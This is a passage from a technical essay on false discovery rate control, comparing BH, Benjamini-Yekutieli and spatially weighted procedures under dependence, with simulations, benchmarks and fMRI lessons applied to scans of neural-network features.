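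If BH rejects null i, changing pᵢ to zero would not alter the list of rejections, because i is already on it. The length of the list is therefore Rᵢ, the number of rejections BH would make if pᵢ were zero, and the limit for pᵢ is α × Rᵢ/m. Rᵢ depends only on the other p-values. If the tests are independent, pᵢ therefore falls below this limit with probability α × Rᵢ/m, and each time it does, it adds 1/Rᵢ to the FDP. Each null thus contributes α/m to the FDR, whatever Rᵢ is, and with m₀ nulls the FDR is α × m₀/m.

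The same argument covers weights chosen before the scan. They multiply the limit for pᵢ by wᵢ, so null i contributes wᵢ × α/m, and the total cannot exceed α because the weights average one. The argument doesn't cover estimated weights, because wᵢ may depend on pᵢ. Even if it doesn't, pᵢ can change other hypotheses' weights and, through them, the length of the list.

The argument also relies on accurate p-values. If the limit is 0.0003, the p-value of a true null must fall below it no more than three times in 10,000. For a sparse feature, which is inactive on most prompts, a t-test may not be that accurate so far into the tail.

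### Dependent tests with fixed weights

In 2001 Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved that the same bound holds under positive regression dependence. Some statements about the p-values, such as "at least 100 of them are above 0.2", stay true when some of the p-values increase. Positive regression dependence means that no such statement becomes less probable as the p-value of a given null rises. The p-values therefore tend to be large or small together, so a null with a small p-value tends to appear on a long list, where one false entry makes up a smaller share.

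For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, the condition holds if no null's statistic is negatively correlated with any other statistic. Network scans can easily break this condition, since a feature that is active on questions may be inactive whenever a feature for statements is active. The GPT-2 scan also used two-sided tests, for which non-negative correlations are not enough in general. Breaking the condition doesn't necessarily make the FDR too high. BH kept the FDR below its target in Efron's simulation with correlated gene data.

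Benjamini and Yekutieli also found a correction that works under any dependence. It divides the target by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 10.7 for 24,576 tests, so a target of 0.05 becomes 0.0047. In the ten-unit example the divisor is 2.9, and the corrected procedure rejects nothing at a target of either 0.05 or 0.10. The correction is less restrictive in a scan with many strong results. The 146 features that passed Holm's procedure in the GPT-2 scan would all pass this one, with a cutoff more than 13 times the Bonferroni cutoff. With ten or fewer discoveries in a scan of that size, Bonferroni is more lenient.

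Blanchard and Roquain (2008), in *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control*, extended the correction to weighted p-values, again under any dependence. Their result requires fixed weights, and Ignatiadis and Huber constructed an example in which the correction fails without them. Every hypothesis in the example is null. Half of the m p-values fall one in each of m/2 equal intervals between 0 and 1, in random order, so the smallest p-value in the scan is always at most 2/m. A weighting rule then gives the whole weight budget, m, to the hypothesis with the smallest p-value, and dividing by this weight reduces that p-value to at most 2/m². At a target FDR of 0.05 and with about 250 or more tests, the corrected procedure always rejects this null hypothesis, so its FDR is 1. The rule is artificial, but it shows that the correction covers dependence among the p-values and not dependence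 between a p-value and its own weight.

Few results cover both at once. *Adaptive FDR control under independence and dependence* (2007), also by Blanchard and Roquain, contains some of the first proofs that procedures that estimate the share of nulls from the data can control the false discovery rate when tests are dependent. These procedures use one share for the whole scan, and the paper describes the theory even for this case as underdeveloped. Fithian and Lei (2020) found very little work on weights that vary between hypotheses when p-values are dependent, and called this "a major gap" in *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence*.

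### The LAWS theorems

Cai and colleagues allow for dependence in their theorems about LAWS, but the results are asymptotic, so they describe what happens as the number of locations grows without limit. In that limit, the FDR is at or below the target, and the probability that a single study's FDP stays below any given level above the target approaches one. Under several conditions, both results hold when LAWS estimates π(s) from the data.

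The locations must form a regular lattice that becomes denser inside a fixed region, like the pixels in photographs of the same scene at increasing resolution. Each location then gains more and more close neighbours, so the kernel can average over many of them even as its bandwidth shrinks. Liang and colleagues replace the lattice with a table of distances for LASLA, but they still assume that the distances from each hypothesis to the others fill their range without gaps, down to zero. A sparse feature whose direction resembles no other has no neighbours at distances near zero. The closest equivalent of a denser lattice in a network would be a series of wider autoencoders trained on the same activations, but their extra features might not fill the gaps evenly.

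The proofs also assume that the local signal probability π(s) is smooth, with two continuous derivatives and limited curvature over the whole region. Cai and colleagues describe their method as needing smoothness in most locations, which is a weaker condition. If π(s) jumps from 0.6 to 0.01 between adjacent features, the kernel averages across the jump, and nulls just outside the high-probability cluster get too much weight.

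The theorems also assume that π(s) lies between some small positive constant and one minus that constant at every location. This excludes a scan with nothing to find, where π(s) is zero everywhere. Ignatiadis and Huber's all-null simulation, in which a procedure with LAWS-type weights exceeded its target, was such a scan. The theorems therefore don't cover a search for a property that the network doesn't represent at all.

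The scan must also contain enough strong signals to make the list long, so that the number of false positives is close to its expected value. For 24,576 tests and a target of 0.05, the formula requires about 36 signals with expected z-values of roughly 3.2 or more. The GPT-2 scan would probably meet this requirement, but a scan with only a dozen real signals would not.

### How much correlation the theorems allow

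LAWS and LASLA share a condition on correlated noise, which is the hardest condition to meet in a network. For each null, it limits the number of test statistics whose correlation with that null's statistic is at least 1/(log m)^(2+γ), where γ is some small positive number. As m grows, this number must become negligible compared with m^κ, for some κ below (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the largest absolute correlation between any two test statistics in the scan.

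With m = 24,576, the natural logarithm of m is about 10.1, so any correlation above roughly 0.01 counts. The allowance depends heavily on r:

| Largest correlation r | (1 − r)/(1 + r) | 24,576 to that power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 231 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.7 |

The count includes the null itself, so r = 0.9 allows no correlated partners. Because r is the maximum over the whole scan, one pair of near-duplicate features reduces the allowance for every null.

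A researcher could hardly check this condition. A correlation estimated from 300 prompts has a standard error of about 0.06, six times the size of the correlations that matter. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take about 40,000 prompts.

The condition also conflicts with the ever-denser lattice. Noise in an image usually extends over some distance, and a denser lattice puts more locations within that distance. The number of neighbours correlated with each null then grows in proportion to m, and adjacent statistics become almost identical. Both conditions can hold only if the noise extends over shorter distances as the lattice gets denser. Wider autoencoders could have the same problem, because features with nearly the same direction will often have nearly the same activations and therefore the same noise. *Powerful Spatial Multiple Testing via Borrowing Neighboring Information*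 (Deng, He and Zhang, 2022) avoids the conflict in the theory of its own spatial procedure by keeping locations a minimum distance apart and letting the region grow instead.

No single scan can satisfy or violate this kind of condition, because it describes how counts grow along an endless series of scans. Putting 24,576 into the formula only gives a sense of scale, and the FDR will not suddenly jump if r is 0.5 and some nulls have 40 correlated partners. The theorems show that LAWS has no bias that persists in very large, weakly correlated scans, which is a point in its favour. But they don't establish whether a target of 5% gives an actual FDR of 5% or 10% with 24,576 features. Li and Barber proved a bound for finite scans with SABHA, which is somewhat above the target by an amount that depends on how flexible the weights are.

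### STRAW's search over k

Wang, Yan and Li's control theorem for STRAW assumes that π(s) is known. It does not cover STRAW's reuse of the p-values to estimate π(s) by smoothing the lfdr or to choose the k that gives the most discoveries.

The effect of the search is easiest to see when every hypothesis is null, because the FDR is then the probability of rejecting anything. Suppose this probability is exactly 0.05 for each of five values of k. The search rejects something whenever at least one of the five values leads to a rejection, so its FDR is between 0.05, if all five always lead to rejections on the same datasets, and 0.25, if no two ever do.

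In a very large scan, using a search to choose k may not push the FDP far above the target. If the FDP were almost certain to stay near or below the target for each k in a short, fixed list, the same would be true for whichever k the search picked. Proving that condition would require a theorem like the one for LAWS that holds for every k in the list, with estimated weights.

### Four nulls that share one fluctuation

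The ten units show how correlated noise can defeat an estimated weight. Suppose that units 2 to 5 are all nulls and that their small p-values came from a single accident in the choice of prompts. With a bandwidth of one unit and τ = 0.5, LAWS gets these values for the units with small p-values:

| Unit | p-value | Estimated π(s) | Weighted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.49 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.88 | 0.0005 |
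| 4 | 0.025 | 0.88 | 0.0033 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.52 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.022 | 0.41 | 0.032 |

The true value of π(s) for units 2 to 5 might be close to zero, but each has neighbours with small p-values, so the estimates are high. The estimates for all ten units add up to 4.2. For a list of these five units, the estimated share of mistakes is 0.038 × 4.2/5, or about 0.03. At a target of 0.05, LAWS reports all five, and at least four of them are false discoveries. BH makes one mistake at the same target, unit 3.

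LASLA leaves out each unit's own p-value, but this barely helps in the middle of the run. The estimate for unit 3 falls only from 0.88 to 0.80, because the same fluctuation also affects units 2 and 4.

Four nulls in a row with independent noise all have p-values of 0.04 or less about once in 390,000 cases, but four that share all of their noise do so once in 25. A scan of 24,576 nulls in groups of four that share all of their noise would contain about 246 of these false clusters. With independent noise, it would most likely contain none.

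Partly shared noise also makes the estimates less reliable, because it reduces the number of independent observations behind each one. Suppose LAWS estimates π(s) in a region without signals by averaging equally over n neighbours, and let c be the correlation between one neighbour's p-value being above τ and another's. The neighbours are then equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With 100 neighbours and τ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.10 when c = 0. When c = 0.1, the neighbours are equivalent to only about 9 independent ones, and the standard deviation is 0.33. Estimates of 0.3 or more would then be fairly common in regions where the true value is zero.

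This problem does not affect the LAWS theorems because, in the limit, the kernel averages over so many locations that a run of four makes no difference. In the ten-unit example, however, the kernel averages over about 2.5 locations.

Another approach is to model the shared noise. Deng and colleagues report a location only if its own test statistic and the average of its neighbours' statistics both pass a cutoff. Their estimate of the number of false positives accounts for the correlation between the two, since one fluctuation can raise both. This requires a good estimate of how noise correlates across the scan. Their theorem is also asymptotic, and they leave open how to prove that the procedure controls false discoveries when it includes location-specific weights.

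### Why cross-weighting needs independent folds

Cross-weighting repairs the BH proof more directly, by computing each hypothesis's weight from other folds so that wᵢ no longer depends on pᵢ. Ignatiadis and Huber prove that, for independent tests, it keeps the FDR within the target in a scan of any size under two conditions. The weights must average one within each fold, and, as Li and Barber require, no weight may depend on the exact size of a p-value small enough to be rejected. Without the second condition, a null with a very small p-value could raise weights in other folds, which could lengthen the list of discoveries and so loosen the limit that its own p-value must meet. LAWS-style counting of large p-values meets this condition if τ is fixed in advance.

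Another theorem covers dependent tests. Tests in the same fold may depend on each other in any way, but different folds must be independent, and the procedure must use the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction.

Independent folds are hard to combine with spatial weights because the neighbours most informative about π(s) are often the ones that share the most noise. If the odd-numbered units form one fold and the even-numbered units the other, the estimate for unit 3 depends almost entirely on units 2 and 4. It rises to 0.98 because the folds exclude unit 3's own p-value but not the noise it shares with those neighbours. Putting units 1 to 5 in one fold and units 6 to 10 in the other would exclude the shared noise, but the nearest unit that could then inform the weight of unit 3 is unit 6, three bandwidths away.

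Ignatiadis and Huber's main example, from genetics, avoids this difficulty. They examined nearly 16 billion pairs on two chromosomes, each pair consisting of a genetic variant and a stretch of the genome whose activity it might affect. The covariate for the weights was the distance between the two. Links are more common at short distances on any chromosome, so weights estimated from one chromosome can be applied to another, and noise on different chromosomes is plausibly independent. A scan of a network could similarly base its weights on a general property, such as how often a feature is active in ordinary text.

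Even then, no way of dividing the features into folds guarantees that the folds are independent when a scan tests every feature on the same 300 prompts. An accident in the choice of prompts can affect features anywhere in the network.

Dividing the prompts does work. A researcher can estimate the weights for all features on one set of prompts and compute the p-values on another, drawn independently. The weights then don't depend on the second set, so Blanchard and Roquain's result for weighted p-values applies under any dependence between features. Units 2 to 5 might still get large weights by chance in the first set, but they would need small p-values again in the second to count as discoveries.

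Splitting one set of prompts in half reduces power because it divides the expected z-value of a signal by about 1.4. A feature that would have had a z-value of 4 and a p-value of 0.00006 has a z-value of 2.8 and a p-value of 0.005 instead. Deng and colleagues reject splitting because it reduces power and because spatial studies often have no independent observations to set aside. The second reason is weaker for language models, since a researcher can usually run more prompts.

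### One scan can be far from the average

Even when the FDR is within its target, correlated noise can produce some lists whose share of false positives is far above that target, as it did in Efron's simulation. With independent tests and long lists this hardly ever happens, because the number of false positives stays close to its average.

Suppose a scan has 24,000 nulls and 200 signals strong enough to pass a fixed cutoff of 0.001 every time. If the nulls are independent, about 24 of them pass as well, and the FDP is between 0.07 and 0.15 in nearly every scan. Now let the nulls form 480 groups of 50 with completely shared noise. The expected number of false positives is still 24, but they arrive 50 at a time:

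| False positives | Share of scans | FDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 0 |
| 50 | 30% | 0.20 |
| 100 or more | 8% | 0.33 or more |

The average FDP is about 0.09, slightly lower than with independent nulls, but in more than a third of the scans at least 20% of the listed findings are false. A researcher with 250 findings could not tell whether the scan had 250 real signals or 200 real signals and one unlucky group.

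Deng and colleagues' simulation of ozone trends gave a less extreme result. They generated data for 697 monitoring stations from a noise model fitted to real measurements, and repeated the analysis 100 times with a target of 0.10. When they tested for declines of more than 0.5 parts per billion a year, SABHA's FDP averaged 0.038, well below the target, but its standard deviation was 0.036, almost as large as the average. Some of that spread would occur even with independent noise.

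The LAWS theorems bound the average FDP and also, in the limit, the FDP of a single study. The single-study bound holds only because the correlation condition rules out cases like the groups of 50.

A researcher with one scan may prefer to control the probability of k or more false positives directly. Rejecting every hypothesis with a p-value below k × α/m keeps this probability at or below α. The expected number of false positives is then at most k × α, and it would exceed that if the probability of k or more were above α. This reasoning holds under any dependence between the p-values, and also with weights fixed in advance. Ignatiadis and Huber extend it to estimated weights when the folds are independent.

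For 24,576 tests, k = 10 and α = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.00002, ten times the Bonferroni cutoff. In the GPT-2 scan, the resulting list would have included at least the 146 features that passed Holm's procedure. If the p-values are accurate, the chance of ten or more false entries is at most 5%. Nine false entries would be about 6% of a list of 146.

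## Tests on simulated and labelled data

Simulations can measure how close the FDR of LAWS or STRAW comes to its target in a scan of ordinary size, which the theorems don't establish. The researcher decides in advance which simulated hypotheses are null, and so can count the false discoveries in every list.

### LAWS in one, two and three dimensions

Cai and colleagues simulated 5,000 hypotheses in a line. The local signal probability π(s) was 0.9 in two blocks of 200 locations, 0.6 in two other blocks of the same size, and 0.01 everywhere else. Test statistics came from a normal distribution centred on zero for nulls and on a value between 2 and 4 for signals. The target false discovery rate was 0.05, and they repeated each setting 200 times. SABHA used the same estimates of π(s) as LAWS, so the two methods differed only in their weights.

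BH, SABHA and LAWS all kept the FDR within the target. LAWS found the most signals and BH the fewest, and the advantage of LAWS was largest when the signals were weak and densely packed. When LAWS had to estimate π(s), its FDR fell below the target because its estimates inside the blocks were too low.

The published results are graphs, but the formulas for the three procedures give approximate figures for the case where π(s) is known. With signals centred 2.5 standard errors from zero, they should find these shares of all signals:

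| π(s) in the four blocks | BH | SABHA | LAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as published | 27% | 57% | 82% |
| 0.1, for comparison | 9% | 9% | 17% |

The large gain in the published design comes from very dense blocks. Where π(s) is 0.9, LAWS accepts p-values up to about 0.39, while the BH cutoff is about 0.002. LAWS therefore reports nearly 360 of the 400 locations in those two blocks, including about 16 of the 40 nulls. If the densest neighbourhoods in a scan contained only 10% signals, LAWS would find only about 20 of the 122 signals, compared with about 10 for BH. The gain also shrinks when signals are strong. In the published design with signals centred 4 standard errors from zero, BH would find 89% of them and LAWS 98%.

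π(s) jumps abruptly at the edges of the blocks, which breaks the smoothness condition in the theorems, yet the FDR stayed within the target. This is reassuring, although few locations in a block of 200 are near an edge. A network with many small clusters would be a harder test. Cai and colleagues also tried a version in which π(s) rises and falls gradually, and the three procedures came out in the same order.

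The two-dimensional simulations used a 200 by 200 grid with signals concentrated in a rectangle or a pair of triangles. The three-dimensional ones used a 20 by 25 by 30 block of locations containing a box dense with signals. LAWS again kept the false discovery rate within 0.05 and found more signals than BH. Cai and colleagues left SABHA out of these tests because it requires hypotheses in a fixed order or in groups.

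Cai and colleagues compared LAWS instead with FDR smoothing, which Wesley Tansey and colleagues published in 2018. FDR smoothing fits a two-group model in which the prior probability of a signal can vary over a graph, and it penalises differences between connected locations. It found more signals than LAWS, but with an FDR that Cai and colleagues call "seriously inflated". Unlike LAWS, it must estimate the density of test statistics among signals, and Wang and colleagues warn that a poor estimate can make the method invalid. The simulation does not show whether a poor estimate caused the inflated FDR.

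### STRAW on a line and a grid

Wang and colleagues tested STRAW on the same line of 5,000 hypotheses, with π(s) between 0.4 and 0.6 in all four blocks. The signals were weaker, centred 1.5 to 2 standard errors from zero. They set the target false discovery rate at 0.10, ran each setting 100 times, and compared STRAW only with BH and LAWS. STRAW searched 19 values of k between 0.5 and 5. Values below 1 make the weights more extreme than those of LAWS. For example, k = 0.5 squares the LAWS weights, so a weight of 9 becomes 81.

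On the line, every procedure had an FDR below 0.10. STRAW found more signals than LAWS, whether π(s) was known or estimated, and BH found the fewest. Both sets of estimates were too low inside the blocks, but STRAW's smoothed lfdr came closer to the true values.

The other main design was an 80 by 80 grid with signals concentrated in a square and a disc. The false discovery rate of the data-driven version of STRAW slightly exceeded the 0.10 target when π(s) in those areas was 0.4, the lowest value tested. This could be chance, because the design should produce lists of about 100 findings, which gives an average over 100 repetitions a standard error of about 0.003. If the excess is real, the estimates of π(s) are a likelier cause than the search over k, because the version with known π(s) used the same search and stayed within the target. A three-dimensional design with 10,000 locations gave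 similar results.

All the signals within a dataset had the same average strength in these experiments, so the experiments don't measure what LAWS and STRAW lose by ignoring differences in signal strength between regions.

### Correlated noise along a line

None of the LAWS or STRAW simulation designs, including those in the appendices, has correlated noise, so a run of small p-values in these simulations is good evidence of clustered signals. In a network scan, such a run could also be an accident of which prompts were chosen.

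Deng and colleagues simulated 900 locations along a line, with noise whose correlation fell with distance. They used a target false discovery rate of 0.10 and 100 repetitions. The table below shows the correlations implied by their three noise models. It also applies the LAWS theorem's condition on dependence, which limits how many test statistics may be noticeably correlated with each null. For 900 tests, a correlation above about 0.02 counts as noticeable.

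| Noise | Correlation between adjacent locations | Correlation five steps apart | Statistics correlated with each null | Number the condition allows | LAWS above target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.26 | 0.02 | 9 | 56 | No |
| Medium | 0.57 | 0.15 | 21 | 6 | Yes |
| Strong | 0.58 | 0.30 | 21 | 6 | Yes |

The numbers the condition allows are only a rough guide, but here they separate the case where LAWS worked from those where it failed. LAWS had the highest FDR of all the procedures under medium and strong correlation. In another experiment, on a two-dimensional map, it found the most signals but also had a higher FDR.

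Other weighted procedures did better. SABHA, with weights that were constant over stretches of the line, controlled the FDR reasonably well at every level of correlation. So did independent hypothesis weighting, an earlier method from Ignatiadis and Huber's group that also uses covariates to set weights. Storey's procedure, which is BH with a single estimate of π for the whole scan, also did reasonably well. Deng and colleagues did not run plain BH, which is stricter than Storey's procedure and would probably have controlled the FDR too. Correlated noise therefore does not rule out weighting in general, since the weights that failed were the ones that could rise steeply over a few locations.

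### Testing a location and its neighbours together

Deng and colleagues' procedure is called 2d-SMT, for two-dimensional spatial multiple testing. It requires a location and its neighbours to pass separate cutoffs. The two dimensions are the two test statistics, one for the location and one for its neighbours, so the method also works when the locations lie along a line. The neighbours' statistic is the sum of the values at a few nearby locations (four in the main simulations), rescaled to have a variance of one.

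The procedure chooses the two cutoffs together. For each pair, it estimates how many nulls would pass both and divides by the number of locations that do, to estimate the share of mistakes. It then picks the pair that gives the longest list while keeping this estimate within the target. If the cutoff for the neighbours is low enough for every location to pass, the basic version is the same as BH.

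The estimate of false positives has to account for the correlation between the two statistics. Suppose a null has only nulls around it, and its own statistic exceeds 2.5 by chance. The neighbours' statistic will also exceed 1 in 16% of such cases if the noise is independent, and in about 68% if the two statistics have a correlation of 0.5. Ignoring that correlation would therefore underestimate these false positives by a factor of about four.

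Nulls next to real signals are also more likely to pass the neighbours' cutoff. To allow for this, the procedure estimates how the average signal strength around a location varies across the scan. It uses only neighbourhoods that don't overlap, so that their noise is less correlated.

In the simulations, 2d-SMT controlled the FDR reasonably well with Storey's estimate of π, the version Deng and colleagues recommend. When they added weights from SABHA or independent hypothesis weighting, the FDR exceeded the target under medium and strong correlation, even though they gave the procedure the exact correlations of the noise. Control was more reliable with 2,000 locations than with 900.

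The gain in power was sometimes very small. In the simulation based on ozone measurements, with the strictest definition of a decline, Storey's procedure found 28.7% of the true declines and the recommended version of 2d-SMT found 29.2%. Adding 2d-SMT to SABHA raised the share found from 42% to 47%, with an average false discovery proportion of 0.052.

This approach suits network scans because they measure every feature on many prompts, so a researcher can estimate the correlations directly. With 300 prompts, each estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, which is too large to check the LAWS condition but small enough to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one near zero.

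### Fitting the local signal probability by likelihood

Perets and Mannor call LAWS and STRAW heuristic. They object that neither has an explicit model of the spatial structure, a clear way to include prior beliefs, or a principled way to choose settings such as the bandwidth. Their own method estimates π(s) for all locations at once by minimising

−Σ log[(1 − π(sᵢ))·f₀(pᵢ) + π(sᵢ)·f₁(pᵢ)] + λ·‖π − π̄‖²

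The sum measures how badly the two-group model fits the p-values. The other term penalises values of π(s) that depart from the overall average π̄, especially those that change quickly between similar locations. A reproducing kernel, a function that scores the similarity of any two locations, determines which changes count as quick. A very large λ forces π(s) to equal π̄ everywhere, which gives the ordinary two-group model. A further penalty keeps π(s) between 0 and 1.

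On a graph, such a kernel can penalise the squared difference in π(s) across each connection, whereas FDR smoothing penalises the absolute difference in a related quantity. Suppose π(s) rises from 0.1 to 0.6 along a path of five connections. The absolute differences add up to 0.5 whether the rise is a single jump or five equal steps. The squared differences add up to 0.25 for the jump and 0.05 for the steps. The squared penalty therefore favours gradual changes, while FDR smoothing tends to produce flat regions with sharp edges.

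The kernel could be the cosine similarity between sparse features, if it meets some mathematical conditions. The number of hypotheses would not be an obstacle, since Perets and Mannor fitted 500,000 on one graphics card in 25 minutes.

Cross-validation sets λ and the kernel's settings by fitting the model to some of the p-values and checking how well it predicts the rest. This is an improvement over borrowing a bandwidth rule from density estimation. But the likelihood treats p-values as independent once π(s) is known. If neighbouring features share noise, some of the held-out p-values share it with those used for fitting, so cross-validation could favour a model that follows the noise.

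In their experiments, Perets and Mannor fitted the density f₁ to all p-values below 0.2. If only 5% of hypotheses are signals, about four fifths of those p-values come from nulls, so the fitted f₁ would mostly describe nulls that look mildly significant rather than signals.

### Two rules for choosing discoveries

Perets and Mannor offer two ways to turn the estimates into a list. Rule 1 first keeps only locations where the estimated prior probability of a null is at or below the target, so at a target of 0.10, π(s) must be at least 0.9. It then calculates the lfdr at each of these locations using the overall π̄, and reports the longest list whose average lfdr is within the target. An isolated feature could never pass the first step, however small its p-value.

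Their proof for Rule 1 requires a gate that does not depend on the p-values under test, such as one from a separate part of the data. Their further claim that the FDR stays within the target however poor the estimate of π(s) is cannot be true in general. Suppose 90% of hypotheses in one half of a scan are signals and the other half has none, so that π̄ is 0.45. If a bad estimate makes the gate admit only the half without signals, the rule will treat the p-values there as if 45% of them came from signals, and any discoveries it reports will be false.

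Rule 2 gives each hypothesis an lfdr, based on its p-value and the local π(s), and a mirror score, calculated the same way from 1 − p. A true null is as likely to have a p-value of 0.996 as one of 0.004, so the number of mirror scores below a cutoff estimates the number of false discoveries below it. The rule uses the largest cutoff at which the number of mirror scores plus one, divided by the number of discoveries, is at most the target. Because of the added one, a list of discoveries needs at least 10 entries at a target of 0.10 and 20 at 0.05.

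A wrong kernel does much less harm to Rule 2, because the mirror scores use the same π(s) as the real ones. Correlated noise is a more serious problem. The proof assumes that a null's p-value is equally likely to be p or 1 − p whatever the other p-values are, which is untrue if its neighbours share its noise. If the choice of prompts happens to give several nulls small p-values, their mirror images are all close to 1, so the rule can't detect the problem.

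### Benchmarks with labels

Perets and Mannor first tested the rules on ten real datasets with artificial p-values. They put most signals in one cluster of data points, flipped 20% of the labels, and drew each p-value separately, so the noise was again independent. At a target of 0.10, Rule 1 had an average FDR of 0.066 and found 90% of the signals. Rule 2 had an FDR of 0.023 and found more signals than any competing method on every dataset. The best competitor, AdaPT, learns p-value cutoffs from covariates and found about 85% of the signals.

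BH and FDR smoothing found less than 65% of the signals on average. The published description does not explain why BH did so poorly. Under the stated distribution, half of the signals have p-values below one in eight million. If a tenth of the hypotheses were signals, BH should have found nearly 90% of them.

The other two benchmarks used p-values calculated from data. One grouped 98,000 simulated particle collisions into about 500 bins of similar events and tested whether each bin had an unusually high rate of events with a low value of a certain reconstructed mass. Labels marked each bin as enriched in signal events or dominated by background. The other tested 3,000 genes for differences in expression between types of breast tumour, using a network of protein interactions as the structure. The target was 0.10 in both.

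| Method | Particle bins: FDR | Particle bins: signals found | Genes: FDR | Genes: signals found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BH | 0.253 | 56% | 0.065 | 64% |
| FDR smoothing | 0.597 | 92% | 0.540 | 95% |
| AdaPT, three versions | 0.200 to 0.223 | 6% to 43% | 0.075 to 0.085 | 46% |
| Rule 1 | 0.093 | 38% | 0.061 | 80% |
| Rule 2 | 0.079 | 34% | 0.063 | 84% |

LAWS and STRAW are missing from these comparisons, so the benchmarks don't show whether the criticism of them matters in practice.

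Perets and Mannor report no repetitions for these two tasks, and the particle results look like proportions from single lists. The published rates for the bins are all consistent with a total of 204 signal-enriched bins. If that total is right, BH would have reported 154 of the 500 bins, 39 of them background. Rule 1 would have reported 86 bins, 8 of them background, and Rule 2 would have reported 76, 6 of them background. FDR smoothing would have reported about 467.

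These counts suggest that the labels don't match the null hypothesis. With 154 discoveries, the BH cutoff was at most 0.031, so about 9 of the roughly 300 background bins should have had p-values that small, but 39 did. Correlated noise is an unlikely explanation because the bins contain different collisions. A better explanation is that the mass used in the test varies between kinds of collision, so a background bin can have an unusually high rate without containing extra signal events. Rejecting the null for that bin would then be correct, but the benchmark would count it as a false discovery.

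On this reading, the low error rates of the two rules show that nearby bins helped to identify signal-enriched bins, but not that the rules control the FDR for the hypotheses under test or that BH failed to control it.

The gene labels have a similar weakness. Genes in 22 pathways related to cancer counted as signals and genes in 4 unrelated pathways as nulls, whether or not their expression differed. Proteins in the same pathway often interact, so the interaction network carries information about the labels. A method that uses the network could therefore find more "signals" by picking out pathway members, without detecting differences in expression any better. Scans of neural networks could have the same problem if researchers checked their findings against automatic feature descriptions, since features with similar directions may well have similar descriptions.

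### Simulating a particular scan

A simulation can show that a procedure fails under particular conditions. LAWS, for example, failed when adjacent test statistics had a correlation of 0.57. It is harder to conclude from a successful simulation that a procedure will work on a network, because nobody knows in advance how dense the network's signals are or how far the noise extends.

Deng and colleagues fitted a noise model to real ozone data, then simulated data from that model. A researcher could do the same with the correlations between a network's features, and plant signals among the simulated features to measure how often each procedure makes mistakes with realistic noise. But the researcher would have to decide where to put the signals. Placing them in groups of similar features would favour LAWS and STRAW, whether or not real signals in the network cluster that way.

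## Lessons from brain imaging

Researchers can also test a procedure on real data that contain no signals. Every finding in such data is false, so they can count mistakes without modeling the noise or deciding where to plant signals. Brain-imaging researchers found a serious error this way in methods that thousands of published studies had used.

### A dead salmon in the scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity, and a typical study tests every voxel for a response to some task. In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues ran such a study on a dead salmon, described in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, with no correction for multiple testing,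 found voxels that appeared to respond. After correction, no active regions remained, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*.

A typical fMRI scan has 130,000 voxels, according to Bennett and colleagues. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* recounts that early studies commonly used an uncorrected p-value cutoff of 0.001. At that cutoff, about 130 voxels would pass even if nothing in the brain responded. The Bonferroni cutoff for that many voxels would be about 0.0000004. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, 41% of which reported no formal correction.

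Any standard correction guards against this mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that similar mistakes occur in network research. A subtler error, which came to light in 2016, affected studies that did correct for multiple tests but used a wrong model of how noise correlates across the brain.

### Testing clusters on people at rest

Single voxels often fail a strict correction, so many fMRI studies test clusters instead. The software first marks every voxel whose p-value is below a cutoff, usually 0.01 or 0.001. It then reports a cluster of adjacent marked voxels if noise alone would produce a cluster that large in at most 5% of studies. The required size depends on how the noise correlates between voxels. If the correlation extends further than the software assumes, noise will produce larger clusters and too many will pass.

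Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson checked this step in *Cluster failure* (2016). They took scans of 499 healthy people resting without a task and analysed them as if the people had followed a schedule, such as 10 seconds of activity and 10 seconds of rest. They tested whether a group responded to the imaginary task, or whether two randomly chosen groups responded differently. They ran about 3 million analyses, 1,000 for each combination of settings, and calculated the share that found any significant effect. Because every null hypothesis was true, this share estimates both the familywise error rate and the FDR.

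The table below gives approximate results for the three main software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, and for a permutation test. The two ranges for corrected clusters come from a reply by AFNI's developers, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*. The range for uncorrected clusters comes from an early version of the study, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*

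| Method | Analyses with a false finding |
|---|---|
| Single voxels, target 5% | Often below 5% |
| Clusters, voxel cutoff 0.001, target 5% | Mostly 5–15% |
| Clusters, voxel cutoff 0.01, target 5% | Mostly 20–40% |
| Any cluster of at least 80 mm³, voxel cutoff 0.001, no formal target | 50–90% |
| Permutation test for clusters, two groups, target 5% | About 5% |

One option in FSL, called FLAME1, had much lower error rates than the rest, often below 5%.

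The permutation test calculates the required cluster size from the data. It shuffles people between the two groups many times, repeats the analysis, and records the largest cluster each time. A cluster in the real comparison must be larger than 95% of these recorded clusters. Because each person's scan stays intact, the shuffled comparisons have the same spatial correlation as the real one, whatever its shape.

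### How far the correlation extended

SPM and FSL assumed that correlation falls with distance along a Gaussian curve, which soon drops to almost zero. Eklund and colleagues measured the real curve by shifting each map of group differences by 1 to 20 mm and correlating it with the original, and found that the curve had a much longer tail.

AFNI has since added a long-tailed model, which combines a Gaussian curve with an exponential one. *Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease* gives the fitted parameters of this model for one study. The middle column below shows the correlations they imply. The last column shows a Gaussian curve that, like the fitted curve, equals 0.5 at 4.4 mm.

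| Distance | Long-tailed model | Matching Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.03 |
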